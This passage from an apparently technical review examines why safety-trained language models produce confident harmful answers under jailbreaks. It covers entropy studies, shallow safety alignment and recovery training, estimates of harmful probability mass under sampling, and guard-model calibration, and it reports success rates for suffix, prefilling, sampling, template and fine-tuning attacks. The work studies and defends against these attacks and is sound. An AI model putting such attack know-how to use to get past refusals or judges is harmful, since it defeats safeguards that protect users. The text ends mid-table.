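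Vector inputs may also produce less conflict between refusing and complying than text does. A text attack can use only existing tokens and may leave the model quite likely to refuse. In an embedding-space attack, any conflict may be resolved during the opening of the answer. Schwinn and colleagues excluded that opening from their measurement, while Shen and colleagues averaged over every token.

Leaving out the opening changes the average entropy of short answers more than that of long ones. If the first ten tokens of a 20-token refusal have an average entropy of 0.1 and the last ten 0.5, dropping the first ten raises the average from 0.3 to 0.5. If the first ten tokens of a 300-token guide have an average entropy of 2 and the rest 1, dropping the first ten lowers the average only from 1.03 to 1. Both changes make the refusal look less confident compared with the guide.

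Schwinn and colleagues saw repetition in some of Llama 2's answers under attack. Repetition would lower entropy as well as perplexity, but Shen and colleagues don't report how common it was in the answers they measured.

The way researchers select harmful answers can also favour low perplexity. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that judges rarely give a high harm score to an answer with high perplexity under the model that wrote it.

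The different baselines and the doubt about which model computed the perplexities may be enough to explain the disagreement. Researchers could settle it by using one model and one decoding method to compare refusals, ordinary helpful answers, and harmful answers obtained by each type of attack. If the harmful answers had about the same entropy as ordinary answers of similar length and format, the gap would be specific to refusals, and the model would be as confident in its harmful answers as in most other things it writes.

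### Uncertainty about the request

Some researchers look for signs of harm in how a model processes a request, before it writes anything. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy at each position of the prompt and at eight depths in the network. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate layer to get probabilities.

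The average entropy over a prompt did little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the trend in entropy across the prompt did better. One measure of this trend is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of positions in which entropy is higher at the later position minus the share in which it is lower. A prompt with entropies of 4, 3, 3.5 and 1 has a τ of −0.67. The same four values in reverse order have the same average but a τ of +0.67.

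This trend is hard to interpret as confidence. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but to rise in Gemma 7B. The signal was clearest in the middle layers and weaker in the last layer, which determines the next token. The Llama and Gemma versions also appear to be pretrained models without safety training, so learning to refuse can hardly explain the pattern in those two. Style may explain some of the signal, because it separated harmful from harmless prompts less well when the harmless ones resembled the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of the prompts led to a harmful answer.

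Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, report that models are less uncertain about more harmful prompts, with a correlation of −0.86 between uncertainty and harmfulness. This sounds like evidence that models are confident when they give harmful answers, but the uncertainty here is not token entropy. The team alters the prompt in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it, and compares the resulting answers:

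uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the answers

A model that gives the same stock refusal to every version has an uncertainty near zero. The team suggests instead that harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous language that makes a model less uncertain. Both explanations fit the correlation. The harmfulness scores came from Google's Perspective API, which detects toxic language, so they may depend heavily on wording.

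Another result in the paper suggests that stock refusals could explain the low uncertainty for at least one attack. An attack that appends an optimised string to the request succeeded every time on Vicuna, one of the two models studied, but only 20% of the time after paraphrasing. Many altered versions of such a prompt therefore probably lead to refusals. An attack that uses nested fictional scenes still succeeded every time after paraphrasing, so its low uncertainty could come from similar harmful answers. We can't tell from the score alone whether the responses were refusals or harmful answers.

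Such a score may still help detect harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues used it to decide how strongly to push a model towards refusing. In their test, Vicuna then answered 96.2% of safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 4% of unsafe ones. When they pushed equally hard on every prompt, it answered only 62.2% of safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 2% of unsafe ones.

### Asking the model how sure it is

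Stated confidence might be a more direct test of whether a model "knows" that it should have refused. Shen and colleagues inferred this knowledge from token probabilities instead of asking the models. A study that asked would need separate questions about whether the answer was correct and whether the model should have given it, because a model could report high confidence both that its instructions for fraud are correct and that it shouldn't have given them. Only the answer to the second question would support the claim that the model "knows" when to refuse.

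Researchers would need to compare these answers with answers to harmless requests on similar subjects. Small models tend to state near-maximum confidence in whatever they write, so a 95% rating for a harmful answer would mean little if a gardening tip got the same rating.

Asking a model whether its answer was appropriate could also change the result. A question in plain English is closer to ordinary safety training than an encoded request or a free vector. The question itself might therefore lead the model to call its answer inappropriate, even if nothing inhibited the answer while the model was writing it. Researchers could check this by asking the same question about harmless answers, and about harmful answers that another model wrote.

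## Safety training that acts mainly on the first words of an answer

Stock openings make the first token of a refusal highly predictable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes these openings. On their account, a safety-trained model learns to begin with a refusal, but if its answer begins another way, it continues much as it would have without safety training. They call this shallow safety alignment. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2025) named the paper one of its three outstanding papers that year.

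If this is right, it largely explains why a harmful answer can be confident. A language model is often confident when it continues a familiar kind of text, and safety training would have changed that only at the start of an answer.

### Comparing two models at each position

Qi and colleagues compared two safety-trained models, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the pretrained base models from which Meta and Google had made them. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both models the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared their probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

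Dₖ = Σᵥ p_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log( p_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Dₖ is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. It is large if the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the base model. In this test, both models only predict the next token of a text that a third model wrote.

The table shows made-up probabilities for the first and fortieth tokens of a harmful guide, treating "anything else" as a single token.

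| Position | Next token | Safety-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of a refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | start of a guide | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | anything else | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 40 | "the" | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 40 | "a" | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 40 | anything else | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The divergence is about 2.16 at the first position and 0.003 at the fortieth. Qi and colleagues found this general pattern in both pairs of models, with much larger divergence for the first few tokens than for later ones. They plot the result as a curve and don't give values in the text.

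The comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because a chat model has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that the differences between base and fine-tuned models also shrink in contexts unrelated to safety as the text gets longer. Some of the decline may therefore have nothing to do with refusal.

### From a small divergence to a confident answer

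In the made-up example, the safety-trained model would begin the guide only once in a hundred attempts. But if something else supplies the beginning, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.90 at position 40, almost the same as the base model does. The total probability of all the harmful answers is a separate question, which Kapoor and colleagues study with trees of possible continuations.

For the two models to be about equally confident, the divergence must be small in absolute terms, not just smaller than at the start. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can differ between the models by more than √(Dₖ/2). This limit is about 0.04 for a divergence of 0.003 and 0.5 for a divergence of 0.5.

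The base model must also be confident, or the two models would only be equally unsure. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, where many different words could come next.

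Qi and colleagues also have more direct evidence from Llama 2 chat, a safety-trained model. They measured the average negative log-probability it gave to the token at each position in 100 harmful answers. This was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest, so the model was less confident in the opening words than in the later ones.

This may not be an effect of safety training, since the first words of an answer are often the least certain anyway. In the preprint of the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that the first tokens also produced the largest training signals on harmless summaries and database queries. They attribute this to the chat model's overconfidence in stock phrases of agreement, which the training answers left out.

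Schwinn and colleagues computed the perplexity of harmful answers under embedding-space attack using only the words after the opening. If the models diverge little on those words, the choice of model for computing perplexity matters less for these answers. It would still matter for the refusals.

### Answers that begin with a refusal or with compliance

Llama 2 chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases by starting base models' answers with one of five refusal openings. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A model can evidently complete a refusal without any safety training, so safety training could make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens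 of its answers, though this experiment doesn't show that it does.

In the opposite experiment, the safety-trained models had to continue harmful answers from their first tokens. Llama 2 chat produced harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests when given five tokens, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty, compared with almost none normally. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only answers rated 5 counted as harmful. In the other 43% of cases with forty tokens, the model may have returned to refusing or written something less harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that safety training had no effect on later tokens.

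Fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that the first tokens determine what the model does. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most for the first tokens. They then added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weaker for the rest, so training could still change the later tokens fairly freely. By the end of training, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with this penalty, 86.2% with the weaker penalty on every token, and 88.9% with no penalty.

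### Why training may change little after the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety data contains almost no answers that begin to comply and then refuse, because people don't naturally write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap. It rewards or penalises answers the model itself produces, and a model that nearly always starts by refusing rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

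Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason. Fine-tuning on a refusal raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.1, this factor is 0.9, but for a later token with a probability of 0.98, because the refusal is already under way, it is only 0.02. Training therefore mostly changes the first token. They prove a more general version of this result for both fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, assuming that the base model gives every late token a probability close to 1.

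Lyu and colleagues' own measurements are far from that assumption, and they acknowledge that the measurements support only a softer version of it. At a probability of 0.5, the push is still 0.5, more than half its strength at the first token in the example. The proof also relies on a bound on how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to changes in the scores. This bound is 2ε when every late token has a probability above 1 − ε. If ε is 0.5, the bound is 1, which holds for any set of probabilities and is therefore uninformative. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how strong it is in real training.

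### Training on answers that recover from a bad start

If the problem is that safety training lacks refusals after harmful openings, developers could add them to the training data. Ordinary safety training raises p(r | x), the probability of a refusal r given only the request x. Qi and colleagues also raised p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ), the probability of a refusal after the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, with k between 1 and 100. They trained Llama 2 chat further on 256 harmful requests, using such an opening half the time, and mixed in harmless instructions to preserve its normal behaviour.

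The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after this recovery training. The suffix attack searches for a string that, when added to the request, makes a compliant opening likely. The sampling attack draws answers under many decoding settings and keeps the most harmful one.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
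| Suffix, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix, second test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge hardly changed. Its KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions of harmful answers, as intended. But Qi and colleagues caution that a model can diverge from its base in a safe or an unsafe direction. The attack results are therefore better evidence of safety than the divergence.

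Extra refusal training can't explain the improvement. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on the same safety data with only plain refusals, harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time. After recovery training, they succeeded 3.8% to 20.9% of the time.

They also tested how far the protection extends. All their recovery examples had harmful openings of 50 tokens, but the tests used shorter and longer ones, and in some the harmful text came partway through a refusal instead of at the start. Each cell shows the percentage success rate after recovery training, with results for harmful text at the start on the left and partway through on the right.

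| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 / 18.4 | 9.0 / 22.3 | 13.2 / 27.6 | 20.9 / 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 / 18.3 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 20.6 / 27.8 | 29.0 / 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 / 13.2 | 13.5 / 17.0 | 22.0 / 23.3 | 22.6 / 24.8 |

The protection was weaker against harmful text that came later in the answer. For Llama 3.1, it also weakened abruptly once the harmful opening was longer than those in training. When Lyu and colleagues instead trained the models on harmful text at varying positions, attacks that placed harmful text partway through a refusal succeeded at most 10.4% of the time on any of the three models. So a model can refuse at the start of an answer and still produce harmful text later, and what it does later depends a good deal on which harmful openings its training included.

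Recovery training may also depend on starting with a model that already refuses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tests a similar method on three pretrained models, with three kinds of safe answer for each. Without any attack, the rate of harmful answers was higher with the method than without it in eight of nine comparisons, though one increase was negligible. With fixed refusals, the rate rose from 42% to 77% for Llama 3 8B but fell from 24% to 16% for Mistral 7B. The paper suggests that unsafe text before the refusal can lead a model to write unsafe answers. Qi and colleagues started from a model that already refused reliably, and trained it on the words of the refusal but not on those of the harmful opening.

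Even the recovery-trained model didn't withstand harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient.

### Evidence from newer and reasoning models

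Qi and colleagues measured the divergence only in Llama 2 and Gemma, which are small by current standards and date from 2023 and 2024. Repeating the measurement requires probabilities from both the safety-trained model and its base model, so outsiders can't do it for most commercial systems.

Later studies of open models support the pattern only in part. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that are more probable under a base model than under the safety-trained model. On harmful requests, the count fell from 45 at the first three positions to 35 after the first fifteen, which the paper interprets as confirmation. But the decline is modest, and the count fell on harmless requests too, from 30 to 25. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the differences in probability.

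How far into an answer safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that introduces training examples in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of tokens from unsafe answers between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Even the standard method evidently had some effect well past the opening.

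In models that reason before they answer, safety training can affect more than the first words. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence from the base model stays high at later tokens on safety data and low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model trained to assess a request before it decides how to respond. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token where the model states its decision, and then gradually vanishes.

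The result also depends on which model is the baseline. Both versions in *ShallowDefend* stay far from the original base model throughout the answer, because they assess the request first, while the base model starts answering immediately. Anyone who compared only the safety-trained version with the base model would see a lasting divergence and might conclude that the safety training was deep.

These two studies test their own training methods, so they don't show what happens in reasoning models generally. They suggest that the position of the decision to comply or refuse matters more than the number of tokens. If 500 tokens of reasoning end in a decision to comply, a reasoning model might then write the harmful answer as confidently as Llama 2 does after a compliant opening.

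### Mismatched generalisation before and after the opening

The first-words explanation can be seen as a case of mismatched generalisation in which safety training covered the request but not the harmful opening. The limited reach of recovery training fits this view.

The two explanations also cover different stages of a failure. When a model answers a harmful request written in Base64, mismatched generalisation can explain why it didn't open with a refusal, if its safety training contained no such requests. The first-words explanation doesn't cover that, but it does explain why the model doesn't stop a few sentences later. Qi and colleagues themselves say that shallow safety training doesn't account for every vulnerability.

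Recovery training could help separate failures in the opening of an answer from failures in its continuation. If a recovery-trained model began to answer encoded requests as often as before but then broke off, the training would have fixed the continuation but not the opening. If it completed the answers as before, the recovery it learned in plain English would not have extended to the encoding.

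A model's ability to recognise harm may also generalise even if its refusals don't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This difference is strong at inserted markers that normally open the assistant's turn, but weak at the answer's own tokens. A model may therefore contain a usable signal that its answer is harmful and still give high probability to the next harmful word.

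## How much probability a model gives to harmful answers

Safety training may make harmful answers very rare even if it acts mainly on the first words of an answer. To measure how rare they are, researchers have to consider all the answers a model could give, not just one.

### What a single refusal leaves open

Many safety tests use one answer per request. A model that gives harmful answers to a request 60% of the time will pass such a test 40% of the time. If n random answers are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a harmful answer is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 0.95 for one answer, about 0.03 for a hundred and about 0.0003 for ten thousand.

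Greedy decoding reveals even less, because it always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and gives each of eighty tokens that begin a compliant answer a probability of 0.01. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" every time, even though the model gives compliance a total probability of 0.8. Repeating the test would usually produce the same answer, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiny numerical differences can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and so change the rest of the answer.

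For a prompt x and continuations y of L tokens, the harmful probability mass is

H_L(x) = Σ_y J(x, y) × p(y | x)

where J(x, y) is 1 if a judge labels the continuation harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 70% of the time, and 5% of those answers later turn harmful. It opens by complying the other 30% of the time, and 90% of those answers become harmful. The total probability of a harmful answer is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305. A refusal that stays a refusal is the most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.665, but ten randomly sampled answers would include at least one harmful one about 97% of the time.

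### Bounded continuation analysis

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations of eight tokens. In October 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed bounded continuation analysis, which computes the sum over a small tree of likely continuations.

They cut the tree with a rule from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). At each step, they keep the most probable next tokens, stopping when the combined probability reaches α or when they have kept k tokens. With their settings of α = 0.99, k = 2 and a depth of eight tokens, the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves. The kept tokens retain their original probabilities, and all the discarded probability goes to a state labelled "unknown". So if the judge labels every leaf correctly, the harmful probability in the tree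 is a lower bound on H₈, and adding the unknown probability gives an upper bound.

If the kept tokens have a combined probability of at least α at every step, the tree covers at least α^L of the total probability, or about 92% with these settings. This guarantee fails if the two most likely tokens at any step have a combined probability below 0.99. That probably happens often, since Gross and colleagues report that Google's Gemma needs three tokens on average to reach even 0.9. If two tokens had a combined probability of 0.9 at every step, the tree would cover only 43% of the total probability. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail, but they don't report how much probability ended up in the unknown state.

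The limit of two tokens matters most at the start of an answer. If a model's two most likely first tokens both lead to refusals, the tree will show almost no probability of a harmful answer. A third token with a probability of 0.02 might nearly always lead to a harmful answer, but the tree would leave it out.

The labels on the leaves are also uncertain. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the four models under test, labels each eight-token continuation as harmful or safe. Eight tokens are rarely enough to contain harmful instructions, so the judge must often predict from the opening what will follow. If it labeled every compliant opening harmful and every refusal safe, the estimated mass in the example above would be 0.30, close to the true 0.305. But if only half of the compliant openings led to harmful answers, the true mass would be 0.185 and the estimate would still be 0.30.

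### Results for four small models

Kapoor and colleagues tested models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first directly and then inside each of 18 known jailbreak templates, such as fictional framings and personas. For the templated requests, they report the largest probability mass on harmful answers from any template. The paper gives one figure per model, presumably an average over requests. The last column shows the share of requests for which at least one randomly sampled answer to a templated version was harmful.

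| Model | Mass, direct request | Largest mass, 18 templates | Any harmful answer, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Under greedy decoding, all four models had an attack success rate of 0% on the direct requests, but Mistral's harmful mass was about 50 times that of the Qwen models and 100 times that of Llama.

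The 0% for Mistral is surprising because Zhang and colleagues' Mistral 7B model refused only 38% of the same requests in plain text, also under greedy decoding. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. But if Mistral often complies under greedy decoding, an ordinary test with a good judge would have revealed some of the risk that the tree appears to uncover.

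To check whether the mass predicts real behaviour, the team drew 100 random answers for each combination of 30 requests and 18 templates, and a different judge labelled them. The rank correlation between the mass and the share of harmful answers was 0.534 for Llama, 0.611 for Mistral, 0.716 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.733 for the larger one. The association remained positive in a regression that accounted for some requests and templates producing harmful answers more often than others. This is good evidence that the first eight tokens carry information about the whole answer.

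However, all 540 combinations used a template, so the correlations don't test the masses for direct requests, where Mistral stood out. The rank correlations also test only the order of prompts within each model, so they would stay the same even if all of a model's masses were twice as high as they should be.

A separate experiment suggests that high mass does not reliably indicate which prompt will produce the most harmful answer. An automated search collected several rewordings of each request, and in 58.3% of the runs on Llama, at least one rewording produced an answer that received the judge's top score for harm. The rewording with the highest mass produced such an answer in only 24.1% of runs.

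The masses under templates are for the template that gives harmful answers the most probability on each request. A typical template may be far less effective for an attacker. For Qwen2.5 7B, choosing the template with the highest mass made harmful answers 7.43 times as frequent as choosing one at random. No template can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a random one succeeded at most 13% of the time. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% for Mistral, so Mistral could be more vulnerable than Qwen under a typical template, even though its largest mass is lower.

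These results also can't show that distance from safety training raises the harmful mass. The templates are well known, and developers may have included some in their safety data. Llama's low mass of 0.144 could mean that its safety training covered the templates better, or that its refusals generalized further beyond the training data. The same analysis of Base64 requests would be more informative, if the model could read the requests and the judge could read the model's answers.

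### Estimates from random answers

Sampling complete answers avoids both the eight-token and two-token limits. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer under greedy decoding and the percentage that got at least one among the 10,000 samples.

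| Model | Greedy | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The models evidently give many harmful answers a small but non-zero probability. But with so many attempts, even a very accurate judge can create false successes. If it mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly record at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's answers was lower, at most about 2 in 100,000 on average, but it could be higher for models that phrase their refusals differently.

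Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the harmful mass with fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, draw answers from this altered model, and correct for the change. If p is the original model's probability of an answer, q the altered model's, and J the judge's label, the estimate from n answers is

Ĥ(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ J(x, yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

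Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the altered model 50% of the time, with the same relative probabilities among harmful answers. Of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful. Each counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is the original model's rate. Sampling 1,000 answers directly from the original model would produce only about one harmful answer, too few for a reliable estimate. In the team's tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match direct sampling.

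The team then had another model reword the requests in ordinary English, without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A sample of 10,000 answers was too small to check the first figure, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

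A plain English paraphrase of a request can change the probability the model gives to harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, even though it doesn't look much further from the safety data than the original. This is a problem for the view that harmful answers come mainly from inputs far from safety training. The safety data may have contained the original wording but not the paraphrase, which would fit that view only if the safety training's coverage were extremely narrow. Alternatively, a more neutral wording may have led the model to write a general discussion that the judge labelled harmful.

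### How the mass varies between requests

A model's average probability of giving a harmful answer doesn't determine how many requests will eventually get one. Suppose one model has a probability of 0.4 on one request in a hundred and zero on the rest, while another has a probability of 0.001 on every request. The first model's average is four times as high. But after 10,000 answers per request, it will have given at least one harmful answer to only 1% of the requests, while the second will have done so for practically all of them.

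Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for probabilities. They derive an approximate rule for the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer:

share after N attempts ≈ share after n attempts × (n / N)^s

A smaller value of the parameter s means that more requests have success probabilities near zero. If s is 0.4 and half of the requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, about 20% of all requests will still not have succeeded after 1,000. If every request had the same success probability, only 0.1% would remain. Using 100 attempts per request, the team predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Each attempt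 can use a new prompt as well as a new answer, so the rule describes an attack as a whole rather than the probability that one prompt gets a harmful answer.

An attack can also leave no requests that a model answers safely nearly every time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B almost always gave harmless answers to most requests. When they added an optimised string of text, even the safest requests had about a 90% chance of a harmless answer. The chance that 50 answers to the same request are all harmless is therefore at most about 0.5%. The share of requests without a harmful answer falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than under the Beta rule.

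In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) scored many answers per prompt and found that they fell into two or three clusters: refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. The most effective attack they examined mainly reduced refusals, without making the compliant answers more harmful. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that unsafe answers are largely distinct from refusals. These findings fit the idea that an answer becomes either a refusal or a compliant answer at the start, and that the harmful answers are much the same whichever attack is used.

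Beyer and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. An attack that optimises text succeeded on 4% of requests when one answer was sampled per request, and on 52% when 50 were sampled. Recovery training had made harmful answers less likely, but under this attack they were still likely enough for repeated sampling to produce them.

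### Larger models and models that reason

Weak evidence suggests that larger models give harmful answers less probability. Kapoor and colleagues found that the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gave harmful answers nearly the same probability. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did better than Llama 3.2 1B, but Olmo 3 7B did better than the larger Phi-4, so size is not the only factor.

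In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) searched models with up to 72 billion weights for any single harmful answer at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length to a harmless request. This search can miss a large harmful mass if the model spreads it over many answers that are each below the threshold. With ten minutes per request, the search succeeded on 24.2% of 128 requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3% for the 70B version. For Qwen2.5, it succeeded on 16.4% at 32 billion weights and 7.8% at 72 billion.

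However, many searches ran out of time, including 69.5% of those on Llama 8B and 41.4% of those on Llama 70B. The true share of requests with such an answer could therefore be from 24% to 94% for the smaller model and from 13% to 55% for the larger. When the team drew random answers instead, the two Llama models were almost equal, at 11.7% and 10.9%. Lin and colleagues also ran compressed versions of the three largest models, and these versions may behave slightly differently from the originals.

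The rules for choosing tokens had a larger effect than model size. The default settings for Llama 3.1 8B allowed only the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. When the settings instead allowed a fixed number of tokens at every step, between 5 and 20, the search found a harmful answer to more than 90% of the requests. A deployed system may never produce some of the rare answers that Angell and colleagues counted, because its settings exclude the necessary tokens.

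Evidence from closed models is limited to sampled answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that which one succeeded more often depended on the number of attempts, with the order reversed by the fifteenth. Halder and colleagues report that a closed model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept the slower pattern of failure under attack, unlike Llama 3.2 3B. Neither result shows how much probability the model gives to harmful answers for a fixed prompt.

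For reasoning models, the measurement has to include both the reasoning and the answer. Angell and colleagues give a version of their formula in which p and q cover both while the judge sees only the answer, but they lacked the computing power to test it. Kapoor and colleagues included a small reasoning model in their search experiments (a version of Llama 8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1), but they don't report its harmful mass. An eight-token tree would usually end within the first sentence of the reasoning, long before the model complies or refuses. A tree with two branches at each token could have 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves after 500 tokens of reasoning, so sampling is more practical for these models.

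## Safety judges and guard models that are confidently wrong on unfamiliar outputs

Angell and colleagues used an automated judge to label 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, far too many for people to read. Most studies of harmful answers also use a judge. The judge is usually a language model, and it can fail for the same reason as the model it judges. Its developers trained it on examples of harmful and harmless text, but an attack may produce an answer unlike any of them, such as half-translated text or a compliant opening followed by gibberish. The judge may then assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label. Guard models work in much the same way, and researchers often use them as judges.

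### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort N labelled texts into bins by the classifier's confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of texts in bin m. Suppose a guard model labels 100 answers, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of the labels are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.70, and 26 of the labels are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

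A low ECE doesn't make a guard model useful. If half of the texts are harmful, a guard that guesses at random with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of about zero. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites the related objection that a low ECE doesn't limit the risk to users, because ECE ignores where in the range of scores the errors lie.

A guard model's reported confidence in a label can be much higher than the probability that it would write that label. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes confidence from the probabilities of the label tokens alone, such as "safe" and "unsafe". If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, its confidence in "unsafe" is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, even though it would most likely have written something else.

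### Guard models under jailbreak attack

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. The table shows the ECE, in percent, of the six that label both prompts and answers. The "ordinary" columns are averages over seven sets of prompts and four sets of answers. One of the seven prompt sets, the plain requests from HarmBench, also has its own column. The jailbreak columns use 602 attack prompts from HarmBench and various models' answers to them.

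| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Plain HarmBench requests | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary answers | Answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
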